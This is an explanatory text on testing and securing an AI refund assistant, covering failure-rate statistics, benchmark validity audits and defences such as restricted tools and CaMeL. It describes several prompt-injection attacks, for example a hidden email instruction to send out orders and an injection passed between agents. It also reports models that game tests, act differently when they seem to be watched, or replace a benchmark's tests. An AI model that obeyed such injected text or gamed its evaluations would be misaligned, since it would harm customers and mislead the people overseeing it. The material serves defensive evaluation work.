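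The shop can follow Srivastava's advice and report wrong refunds in money and leaked addresses as the chance of a leak. It then doesn't need to decide how many wrong refunds equal one leaked address. It does need to define each failure before counting it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, while the broadest also counts gibberish, as well as other replies that should have been refusals.

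### Success on every run

A language model can give different answers to the same request. If an assistant succeeds on a task 95 percent of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent.

An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose assistant A succeeds 95 percent of the time on each of 100 tasks, while assistant B always succeeds on 95 of them and always fails on the other five. Both average 95 percent, but B succeeds in all eight of eight attempts on 95 tasks, while A does so on only about 66. B's failures are easier to manage because a business can find the five tasks and send them to an employee.

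To measure the difference, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed. An assistant that always fails would get a perfect score, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

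This is one of twelve measures in their study. The others cover whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, how well it copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Reliability improved only slightly over that period, though more in customer service than on the general tasks. Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many were still sensitive to rewording.

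Recent models broke fewer rules. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and handling refunds is the refund assistant's main job. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded 24 of the original 50 for errors. A language model judged the violations, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

Repeating a test doesn't create a new independent case. The shop's 40 conversations about repeated refunds, run five times each, produce 200 results. If none fails, treating all 200 as independent gives an upper bound of about 1.5 percent on the failure rate. But if failure depends entirely on the conversation, as it does for assistant B, there are only 40 independent cases and the bound is about 7 percent.

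### When attackers choose the inputs

An average over ordinary requests can badly understate the risk from attackers. If a trick works on 2 percent of attempts, a customer who tries it 50 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. The number of people using a trick can also change quickly, because people copy what works. A trick that nobody used last month may appear in hundreds of conversations after someone posts it online. Srivastava therefore limits any estimate of misuse to the system version and the amount of attacker effort that the testers tried.

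The measured rate also depends on the attackers' skill. Kaur argues that a red team's results are informative only if the team usually breaks weak systems and usually fails against strong ones. If a hypothetical team breaks 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of strong ones, a failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If it breaks 90 percent of both, the result provides no evidence. A shop rarely knows its testers' real rates, but it could estimate them by planting a few weaknesses in a test copy and seeing how many the team finds.

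Researchers can also search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then correcting the count to estimate the original model's rate. This method needs fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also estimates the rate only for a given query and can't predict which queries an attacker will choose.

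For deliberate fraud, the shop may learn more from the largest possible loss than from the average. Even with the $100 limit on unapproved refunds, if 500 customers with one order each copied a trick over a weekend, they could cost the shop up to $50,000 before anyone returned to work. The shop can calculate this without guessing how many customers are dishonest in a normal month.

### Deciding what is good enough

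The shop can work backwards from the loss it will accept. If it can tolerate $300 a month in wrong refunds, the highest acceptable failure rate is

$300 / (2,000 requests × $60) = 0.25 percent

Showing this would take about 1,200 tests without a failure. Srivastava would require the shop to set a threshold before testing and to pass the assistant only if the upper bound, not just the observed rate, is below that threshold.

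For some failures, such as revealing a customer's address, the shop may decide that a single case blocks the release. This rule is sensible, but passing doesn't show that the failure never happens, and a shop can make passing easier by running fewer tests. An assistant that leaks an address in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations has a 96 percent chance of passing 40 tests but a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000. The shop therefore has to set the number of tests as well as the rule.

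When there is no obvious absolute threshold, Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with an earlier version, with people doing the same work, or with similar systems. An earlier version is the easiest to compare, because the shop can run both on the same tests. But if the old assistant was bad, beating it proves little. The failure rate could also rise by 5 percentage points over ten updates if the shop accepts each new version that is up to half a point worse than the last. A new ability, such as issuing gift vouchers, has no earlier version to compare it with.

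Comparing the assistant with employees shows whether it does the job better than the people who would otherwise do it. The shop could give both the same 200 past requests and have a supervisor grade the decisions without knowing who made them. If the employees made four mistakes and the assistant made three, the difference would be too small to show which was better. Even if their error rates were equal, the risks might differ, because ten employees tend to make different mistakes, while one assistant can repeat the same mistake in every conversation until somebody notices.

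Risk also depends on how closely people supervise the system. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if a person checks its work, yet unacceptable if it acts alone. The shop could reasonably let such an assistant draft refund decisions for employees to review long before letting it issue refunds on its own.

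## Checking whether a benchmark measures the risk it names

A limit of 0.25 percent on wrong refunds helps the shop only if the shop's test measures wrong refunds. Validity is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support a particular use of a score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, takes this definition from Michael Kane's work on educational testing. By this definition, a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The shop's 40 conversations about repeated refunds may help it decide whether to let the assistant pay refunds, but they don't support a claim that the assistant treats customers fairly.

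A repeatable test gives about the same score each time, but it may still not measure the risk it names. If the order records in the test copy are never out of date, the assistant will pass the test for repeated refunds every time, even though the real shop, where records are sometimes out of date, keeps paying some customers twice. More runs would not reveal the problem and would make the shop more confident in the wrong answer.

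### An agent that passes by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a scoring error in τ-bench, a test much like the refund assistant's. It simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow the customer to change. The agent should refuse, so the grader passes it if the database is unchanged at the end.

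An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35 percent. The agent that returns empty replies passes 6 percent of the retail tasks.

They judge a benchmark by two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The airline tasks fail this condition because the empty agent passes some of them without any knowledge of tickets. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the task. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications, failed this condition. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and gets information from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking that the command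 had run, so an agent could pass by putting the command's name anywhere in a query. This inflated the agents' success rate by about 33 percentage points.

Benchmark errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This made one agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low.

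Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Most of the ten measure what agents can do rather than how safe they are, but safety tests can have the same flaws.

### A program that always answers "unsafe"

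R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, gives a model the logs of agents at work and asks whether each log is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe logs that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" without reading anything. It catches every unsafe log, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of logs that are unsafe, π, which is 301 out of 571, or 0.527. Its score is therefore

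F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.690

Of the 21 models that gave usable answers, five scored below this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe logs from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini cleared 97 percent of the safe logs but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

The F1 score is very repeatable. When Wang and colleagues randomly split the logs in half, the models' F1 scores on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93. But a high F1 doesn't show that a model can tell safe logs from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the share of safe logs and the share of unsafe logs that a model classifies correctly, and the program scores only 0.5 on it.

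A shop could make the same mistake with a fraud filter. If half of the refund requests in its test set were fraudulent, a filter that blocked every request would have an F1 of 0.67.

### Whether one safety score can replace another

A developer choosing a model for an agent might look at only one safety benchmark. To find out whether the choice of benchmark matters, Wang and colleagues ran four on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Besides R-Judge, they used AgentHarm, which measures how much of a malicious task an agent completes, and two tests of prompt injection, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Only five models had AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers the 18 models with scores on all three of the other benchmarks.

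The table shows four of those models. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Safe logs correctly cleared (R-Judge) | Resistance to injection (InjecAgent) | Safety on malicious tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the worst at clearing safe logs, and the second worst at resisting injection. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may do well on it partly because it can't complete the tasks. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so their results can reasonably differ, but a developer can't use one in place of another. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

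The audit also shows that results from a small group of models can be misleading. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between clearing safe logs and safety on AgentHarm was +0.02. Across the first seven, it was −0.64, which could easily have been explained as a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also flag safe logs as dangerous. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

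The study then compared the safety scores with three outside measures, after adjusting for the models' results on two tests of general knowledge. The first measure was success on 40 simulated retail-service tasks. General knowledge correlated with success at +0.60, but none of the three safety benchmarks had a detectable relationship with success after the adjustment. With so few models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so a useful relationship may still exist.

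The second measure was how well models resisted jailbreaks. After the adjustment, its correlation with AgentHarm was +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95 percent interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The correlation therefore suggests that AgentHarm measures this behaviour reasonably well, but it isn't evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

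The third measure used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models behaved worse in the original group of 21 (−0.44). The relationship was weaker in a group of 40 (−0.16), but that difference could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each benchmark. They also planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they call all of their analysis exploratory. The ranking disagreements are easier to trust than the correlations with outside measures because the disagreements are visible directly in the scores.

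### Benchmarks that share a label

Two benchmarks meant to measure bias should rank models in a similar order. A bias benchmark's rankings also shouldn't match those of reasoning tests more closely than those of other bias tests. Social scientists call these checks convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted these checks to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared the model rankings. They left out four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings.

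Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with each other. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Tests of reasoning and knowledge correlated much better, but a reasoning test was often as similar to a knowledge test as to another reasoning test. The results did support the distinction between refusal and over-refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of test ranked models in roughly opposite orders, as their designers would expect.

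Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, the bias benchmark in Gringras's scaffold experiments, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one BBQ-style question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. This result matters most to someone reading a developer's scores, because recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result. A higher score in a new release may mean that the model reads more carefully, which would help a refund assistant but wouldn't show that it treats customers equally.

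The scoring method also had a large effect. Benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks for the same concept did. If a shop used the same model to grade its privacy and rudeness tests, the two scores might rise together because of the grader's tendencies.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is badly made, because a concept such as refusal may have several parts. For example, a model that refuses to explain weapons may still write insults. The study used only single questions and answers, so it doesn't show how well benchmarks for agents agree.

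### What most safety benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can measure its chosen risk well and still miss the one that matters to the shop. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks in them. Of these, 170, or 81 percent, test only known risks defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already expect. Five cover problems that specialists know well but safety testers rarely consider, such as inputs unlike the training data, and only two look for failures that nobody had foreseen. Just 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

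A good result on most of these benchmarks is therefore evidence about the problems somebody listed in advance. The refund assistant's repeated payments depend on the timing of one shop's database, so such a list is unlikely to include them.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79 percent, rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. A pass rate counts a wrong $5 refund and an email containing the whole customer list as one failure each. Even a graded score may not reflect how bad the failures are, since few benchmarks justify their severity levels. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

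### Rating the benchmarks themselves

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchRisk, which applies risk management to benchmarks. The harm to avoid is a bad decision by someone who relied on a benchmark's score. The researchers studied 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users, and 196 mitigations. They rated the severity of each failure and initially assumed that it was certain to happen. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce a failure's severity or likelihood.

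For example, developers may rerun a benchmark until they get a good score. This failure has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access to the benchmark cuts the likelihood of this failure from 1 to 0.3, so the risk (severity times likelihood) falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and the benchmark gets the difference, 0.56 points. The points count towards five separate scores, each from 0 to 100, for whether the benchmark is correct, consistent, comprehensive and easy to understand, and how long it will stay useful.

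AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, but scored only 51 for comprehensiveness. Most of the benchmarks scored poorly for how long they will stay useful, and BBQ and TruthfulQA scored zero. Academic researchers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, but developers can then train models on those questions, deliberately or not.

BenchRisk's scores depend on expert judgement. Five of the researchers rated BBQ separately and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.53). Some of the researchers had also helped to create three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate. BenchRisk rates a benchmark's precautions, and McGregor and colleagues don't test whether people who use the high-scoring benchmarks make better decisions. BenchRisk's list of failures is probably more useful to the shop than its ranking.

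### Models that behave differently in tests

These checks all assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes experiments on whether models change their behaviour when they appear to be monitored. It also cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models exploited the test software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. The survey cautions that these examples come from particular tasks and scaffolds and don't show how common the behaviour is.

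Training on many exam-like questions could make a model answer more carefully whenever a prompt resembles an exam, even if the model has no intent to deceive. As a made-up example, suppose the refund assistant fails in 5 percent of ordinary conversations but never in ones that look like a test, and 80 percent of the conversations the shop tests it on look like one. The measured failure rate would be 0.2 × 5 = 1 percent, and testing ten thousand more conversations of the same kind would give the same result.

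The shop's tests may be easy to distinguish from real use. The customers might all have addresses at the same invented domain, and the order numbers might run from 1 to 40. A tester can make these details resemble real records, leave the requests unchanged, and run the tests again. If the failure rate is clearly higher, that suggests the model had responded to the signs of a test. An unchanged rate is harder to interpret, because the model might detect that both versions are tests, or detect neither.

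### From test scores to outcomes in use

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested each one in three ways. In model testing, each application answered a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break its guardrails. In field testing, people used it for a realistic task, such as planning a meal around their own dietary needs. NIST counted both releasing forbidden information and withholding permitted information as guardrail violations.

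NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. They run from 0 to 10, and higher means more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task. But within each row, the kind of test made a large difference to the measured risk. The meal planner looked riskiest when it answered fixed prompts, and the TV guide looked riskiest when ordinary people used it. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, since only the tests with people included questionnaires. The model test for the meal planner also had just eight prompts.

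Field testing is closer to real use than a benchmark, but it still doesn't record harm. The questionnaire covered how likely people were to cook the meal that the application recommended, but not what happened afterwards. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations, which may encourage larger trials.

There is therefore little direct evidence that benchmark scores predict harm. Wang and colleagues say that none of their outside measures estimates harm in deployment. The closest evidence is OpenAI's comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour after release. Replays of real conversations predicted changes in misbehaviour much better than deliberately difficult prompts did, but the study counted bad replies rather than the damage they caused. The shop is better placed than most to check whether scores predict harm, because its ledger records many of its losses.

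### Checking the refund assistant's test

Before relying on its 40 conversations about repeated refunds, the shop can make seven checks.

1. Write down the decision. The shop wants to know whether the assistant may pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. These conversations cover only one hazard, so a bad result can block the release, but a good one can't justify it alone.

2. Run simple scripts through the whole set. One that sends every case to an employee should fail, because of the shop's limit of one forwarded request in five.

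3. Remove the hazard. If most of the failures remain when the order database is up to date, the test may be measuring something else, such as how well the assistant understands misspelled messages.

4. Keep the answers out of reach. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark that Zhu and colleagues examined, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passed. The refund assistant should have no access to the expected results, and it should be able to change the ledger only through the payment tool.

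5. Disguise the test. The customers' names, email addresses and order numbers should look like those in the shop's own records.

6. Set a date for review. The shop should repeat these checks whenever it changes the policy, the database or the payment software, and at least once a year.

7. Compare the result with the real ledger. A short program can find every item on which the shop has refunded more than the price. If the assistant passes all 40 conversations but the program still finds repeated refunds that the assistant paid, the test has missed a cause, and each of those refunds can become a new test item.

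## Choosing where in the system to put a mitigation

Once the shop trusts its tests, it can use a failed test to decide what to change. Suppose a logged-in customer asks where her headphones are but swaps two digits of her order number. The assistant replies with the delivery date and street address of the stranger who placed that order. This breaks the shop's rule that no reply may contain another account's data. The address could have come from the document store, the order records or the model. The output filter, which checks replies before they go out, should have stopped it.

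### Finding the component to change

The tester starts by searching the log for the first place the address appears. The retrieved policy passages don't contain it. The model calls the lookup tool with the mistyped order number, and the tool returns the whole record, including the address. The model copies the address into its reply. The output filter searches only for card numbers and email addresses, so it lets the reply through.

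The log has to cover what components send each other as well as what the customer receives. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems in which several agents share a task. Private data leaked somewhere in 68.9 percent of runs but reached the final output in only 27.2 percent, so checking only final outputs would have missed the leak in 41.7 percent of runs. The models date from 2024, and the benchmark counts needless sharing between agents as a leak, which a shop might consider less serious than revealing the data to a stranger.

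Next, the tester checks each component separately. She calls the lookup tool from the customer's session with the stranger's order number, and it returns the record, so its permissions are too broad. She sends the reply through the filter alone and confirms that the filter doesn't catch it. She replays the saved prompt to see how often the model repeats the address even though the name on the order isn't the customer's.

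These checks reveal three weak components. To learn which repair would prevent the leak, the tester changes one component at a time and runs the whole test 20 times. The results might look like this (the figures are made up).

| Change | Runs that leak the address, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Empty document store | 14 |
| Different model | 6 |
| Output filter that also checks street addresses | 2 |
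| Lookup tool limited to the customer's own orders | 0 |

The document store is not involved in this leak. A new filter would catch most leaks but miss an address that the model has shortened. Limiting the lookup tool prevents the leak however the model words its reply, because the model never receives the stranger's record.

Changing one component at a time can mislead when a failure has two causes and either is enough to produce it. If an old complaint in the document store also contained the address, the assistant might still leak it after the shop repaired the tool. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such interactions matter in simulated customer service for a telecom company. It prepared replacements for five parts of an agent, such as its instructions and its policy text, and tried them alone and in combination on 220 tasks. Of the 1,100 pairs of a task and a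 part, 515 showed an effect in at least one combination, but single replacements revealed only 59 of these. Each test had only two repetitions, so chance may explain some of the effects, but the shop should try pairs of changes when no single change works.

Reading the log is a poor way to choose a repair. In the same study, a language model that read the full log and a description of each replacement chose one that worked in 41 percent of failures, while a random choice would have worked in 37 percent. A method that Yuan and colleagues trained on the results of earlier replacements chose one that worked in 81 percent. Rerunning the unchanged agent succeeded in 12 percent of the failed cases, so one good run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

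A tester can save time by restarting a failed run from the middle. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a single step many times to measure how much the final outcome changes. However, a restored copy may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools failed at random. When 5 percent of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and when 20 percent failed, 20 runs differed. The copies agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool failed. Saving that position removed every difference. None of the differences changed a final score, and the test used a fixed script instead of a language model.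 The shop's simulated payment tool also fails at random, so its saved state should still include this position.

### Seven places to intervene

Three parties can make changes. The model provider trains the model, the system builder assembles the application, and the operator runs it. A shop that builds its own assistant is both builder and operator. The table shows how each kind of change applies to the leaked address.

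| Place | Effect on the leak | Main cost | Typical failure | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A more careful model notices the wrong name on the order | Repeating every other test | The new model is worse on another risk | Provider trains it, builder chooses it |
| System prompt | Tells the model to share only the customer's own details | Very little | The model sometimes ignores it | Builder |
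| Retrieval controls | Keep personal data out of the document store | Checking the documents | Somebody overlooks a document | Builder and operator |
| Input and output filters | Block replies that contain another customer's address | Delays and wrongly blocked replies | Unusual wording gets through | Builder |
| Tool permissions | Return only orders from the logged-in account | Some programming, and a few honest requests fail | Another tool still has broad access | Builder |
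| Human approval | An employee reads the reply first | Staff time and slower replies | A tired employee approves it | Operator |
| Redesign | The reply links to the customer's order page and contains no address | Rebuilding, and less flexible conversations | Customers ask for something the designer didn't foresee | Builder |

### Changing the model, its instructions or its filters

The choice of model can make a large difference. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the AgentDojo benchmark to multi-agent systems and ran 949 prompt-injection tests on each of five models with no added defence.

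| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

Flash Lite probably looks safe mainly because it can't complete most tasks, including the attacker's. GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable despite its result of zero, because a determined attacker can write better attacks than those in a fixed benchmark. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models obeyed some, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

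A model that resists one risk may do badly on another. In *ATrust* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 obeyed 8.3 percent of AgentDojo's attacks, compared with 51.2 percent for Qwen3-Coder. But Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi-K2.5, leaked personal information in about 90 percent of Guo and colleagues' privacy tasks.

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change, so the shop may as well try adding a safety prompt there. But Gupta and colleagues found that the same kind of safety prompt helped some models greatly and others hardly at all.

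Filters fail in more predictable ways. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture shop whose chatbot uses a classifier to reject messages that aren't about furniture. The classifier makes one decision per message, so an attacker can get a forbidden request past it by including a question about sofas in the same message. A filter for leaked addresses can be more reliable if ordinary code checks each address in a reply against the customer's account. But a filter on the final reply can't stop data that has already left through a tool call.

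If an employee spent two minutes deciding whether to approve each of the 2,000 refund requests a month, the work would take about 67 hours. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, although they don't measure how often. The shop would do better to require approval only for large refunds than to ask someone to read every reply.

### Limiting what the model receives and can do

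The lookup tool can itself limit each customer to her own orders. When the customer logs in, the shop's code attaches her account number to the session. The tool reads the number from the session and refuses to look up orders from any other account. The model can't supply a different account number, so neither a typing error nor a clever message gives it access to a stranger's order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the same restriction in their furniture shop example.

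The shop can also withhold data that the model doesn't need. The courier's software needs the customer's address, but the assistant can usually answer a question about delivery without it. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested a general version of this idea. Its system stores sensitive data outside the software that runs the agent and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. To send a document, the agent passes on the reference number, and a separate program retrieves the document only after checking the whole request, including the recipient.

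On AgentLeak's attack cases, an undefended agent built on GPT-4o-mini leaked data in 94.0 percent of runs. Adding Faramesh, a defence that controls the agent's actions, left the figure at 94.0 percent, while SecureClaw reduced it to 3.2 percent. Faramesh had blocked every attack on another benchmark, so a safeguard can stop forbidden actions without preventing leaks. An agent that already has private data can reveal it in a message that the action check doesn't cover. SecureClaw's summaries release some information on purpose, so somebody has to decide what they may contain.

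### Separating instructions from data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. In the simplest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. Other designs fix the plan before the model reads any outside data, or give each document to a separate model with no tools. Another removes the user's message from the prompt before the model writes its reply, so the message can't influence the wording.

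*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which develops this principle furthest. Suppose a customer forwards an email from the courier and asks the assistant to check on her parcel. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the shop's last ten orders to an outside address.

1. A planning model receives the customer's request and a description of the tools, but not the forwarded email. It writes a short program that finds the tracking number in the email, looks up the parcel and emails the result to the customer.
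2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the tracking number from the email.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. For example, only the account holder may read a delivery record.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the shop's rules. One rule forbids emailing a delivery record to anyone who may not read it.

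The hidden instruction may mislead the reading model, but that model can't send anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the program contains no step that sends ten orders. The attacker can still make the reading model return a false tracking number, which might belong to a stranger's parcel. The program then looks up the wrong record, but the rule in step 4 stops the software from emailing it to the customer.

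This protection has drawbacks. Ma and Schmid report results for all of AgentDojo, while Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on its banking tasks and compared it with their own design, Randori. The banking figures in the table are for GPT-5.2.

| Tasks | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No defence | 31.5% | 70.1% |
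| All | Progent, which restricts tool calls by rule | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| All | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| All | CaMeL | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Banking | CaMeL without data rules | 0.4% | 66.7% |
| Banking | CaMeL with data rules | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Banking | Randori | 0.5% | 75.0% |

Both teams were testing a rival's design against their own, and some of the CaMeL banking runs didn't finish. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who build on CaMeL, also found that it lowered the completion rate on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, even without data rules. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before the contents of the data were available to it. In the shop, the program might not cover the case where the customer has two parcels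 and the assistant needs to ask which one she means.

The banking results also suggest that most of the protection comes from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attack needed an action that a sensible plan would never include, so fixing the plan was usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already included the action the attacker wanted, such as a payment, and only the data rules could prevent misuse. Randori can complete more tasks because it lets the planning model declare in advance that a particular piece of untrusted data may be used. Its two failures came from a task that told the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, after an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The data rules couldn't prevent this because they check where data came from, and the false bill came from the same file as a real one would.

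Protecting each agent separately may not protect a system of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. One agent read the applicant database, where an attacker had planted an instruction, and another sent messages. The coordinating agent put the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker, even though CaMeL protected each of the three agents. Across the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it, and the remaining successes all followed this pattern. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero.

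Separation can also increase running costs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a CaMeL-style agent for operating computers used about 1.9 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) as an undefended one. A rival design that called its planning model again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

For the refund assistant, the full design is probably not worth adopting. CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, but the shop's most likely attacker is the user, who could ask for a refund she isn't owed. The shop can get much of the benefit by limiting lookups to the logged-in account and letting the email tool send only to that account's registered address. If the assistant later reads attachments or web pages, the case for separate planning and reading models will be stronger.

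### How much a second safeguard adds

The shop may want more than one safeguard for its most expensive failures. How much a second one adds depends on whether it catches the cases that the first one misses:

share that passes both = share the filter misses × share of those that the approver also misses

If a filter misses 10 percent of wrong refund requests and an approver misses 20 percent, 2 percent get past both when the misses are independent, but up to 10 percent can when both miss the same requests. A tester can measure the combined rate by running 1,000 wrong requests through the filter and giving the approver the 100 that it misses. If the approver accepts 60 of them, 6 percent of wrong requests get past both.

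If both safeguards fail on the same requests because they use the same outdated order records, showing the approver the payment ledger would probably help more than adding a second approver who sees the same old data. Attackers also make the safeguards' failures less likely to be independent, because they can keep changing a request until it passes both.

Each safeguard also blocks some valid refund requests. If the filter blocks 3 percent of valid requests and the approver rejects 4 percent of the rest, the shop refuses about 7 percent of the refunds it owes (1 − 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.07).

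### Who has to act, and what EU law requires

A shop that buys a finished assistant may not be able to fix the lookup tool, because only the supplier can change the code. The shop can still remove addresses from the data it shares with the assistant, lower the limit for refunds made without approval, or switch the assistant off. Before signing a contract, it should make sure it will have access to the logs, since without them it can't show the supplier where a failure began.

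The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between models and systems. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give system builders the information they need to understand the models' abilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

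For systems, the duties depend mainly on how the system is used. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and judging whether people qualify for credit. The builder of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life and design it to keep logs and let people oversee it. The operator, whom the Act calls the deployer, must follow the builder's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

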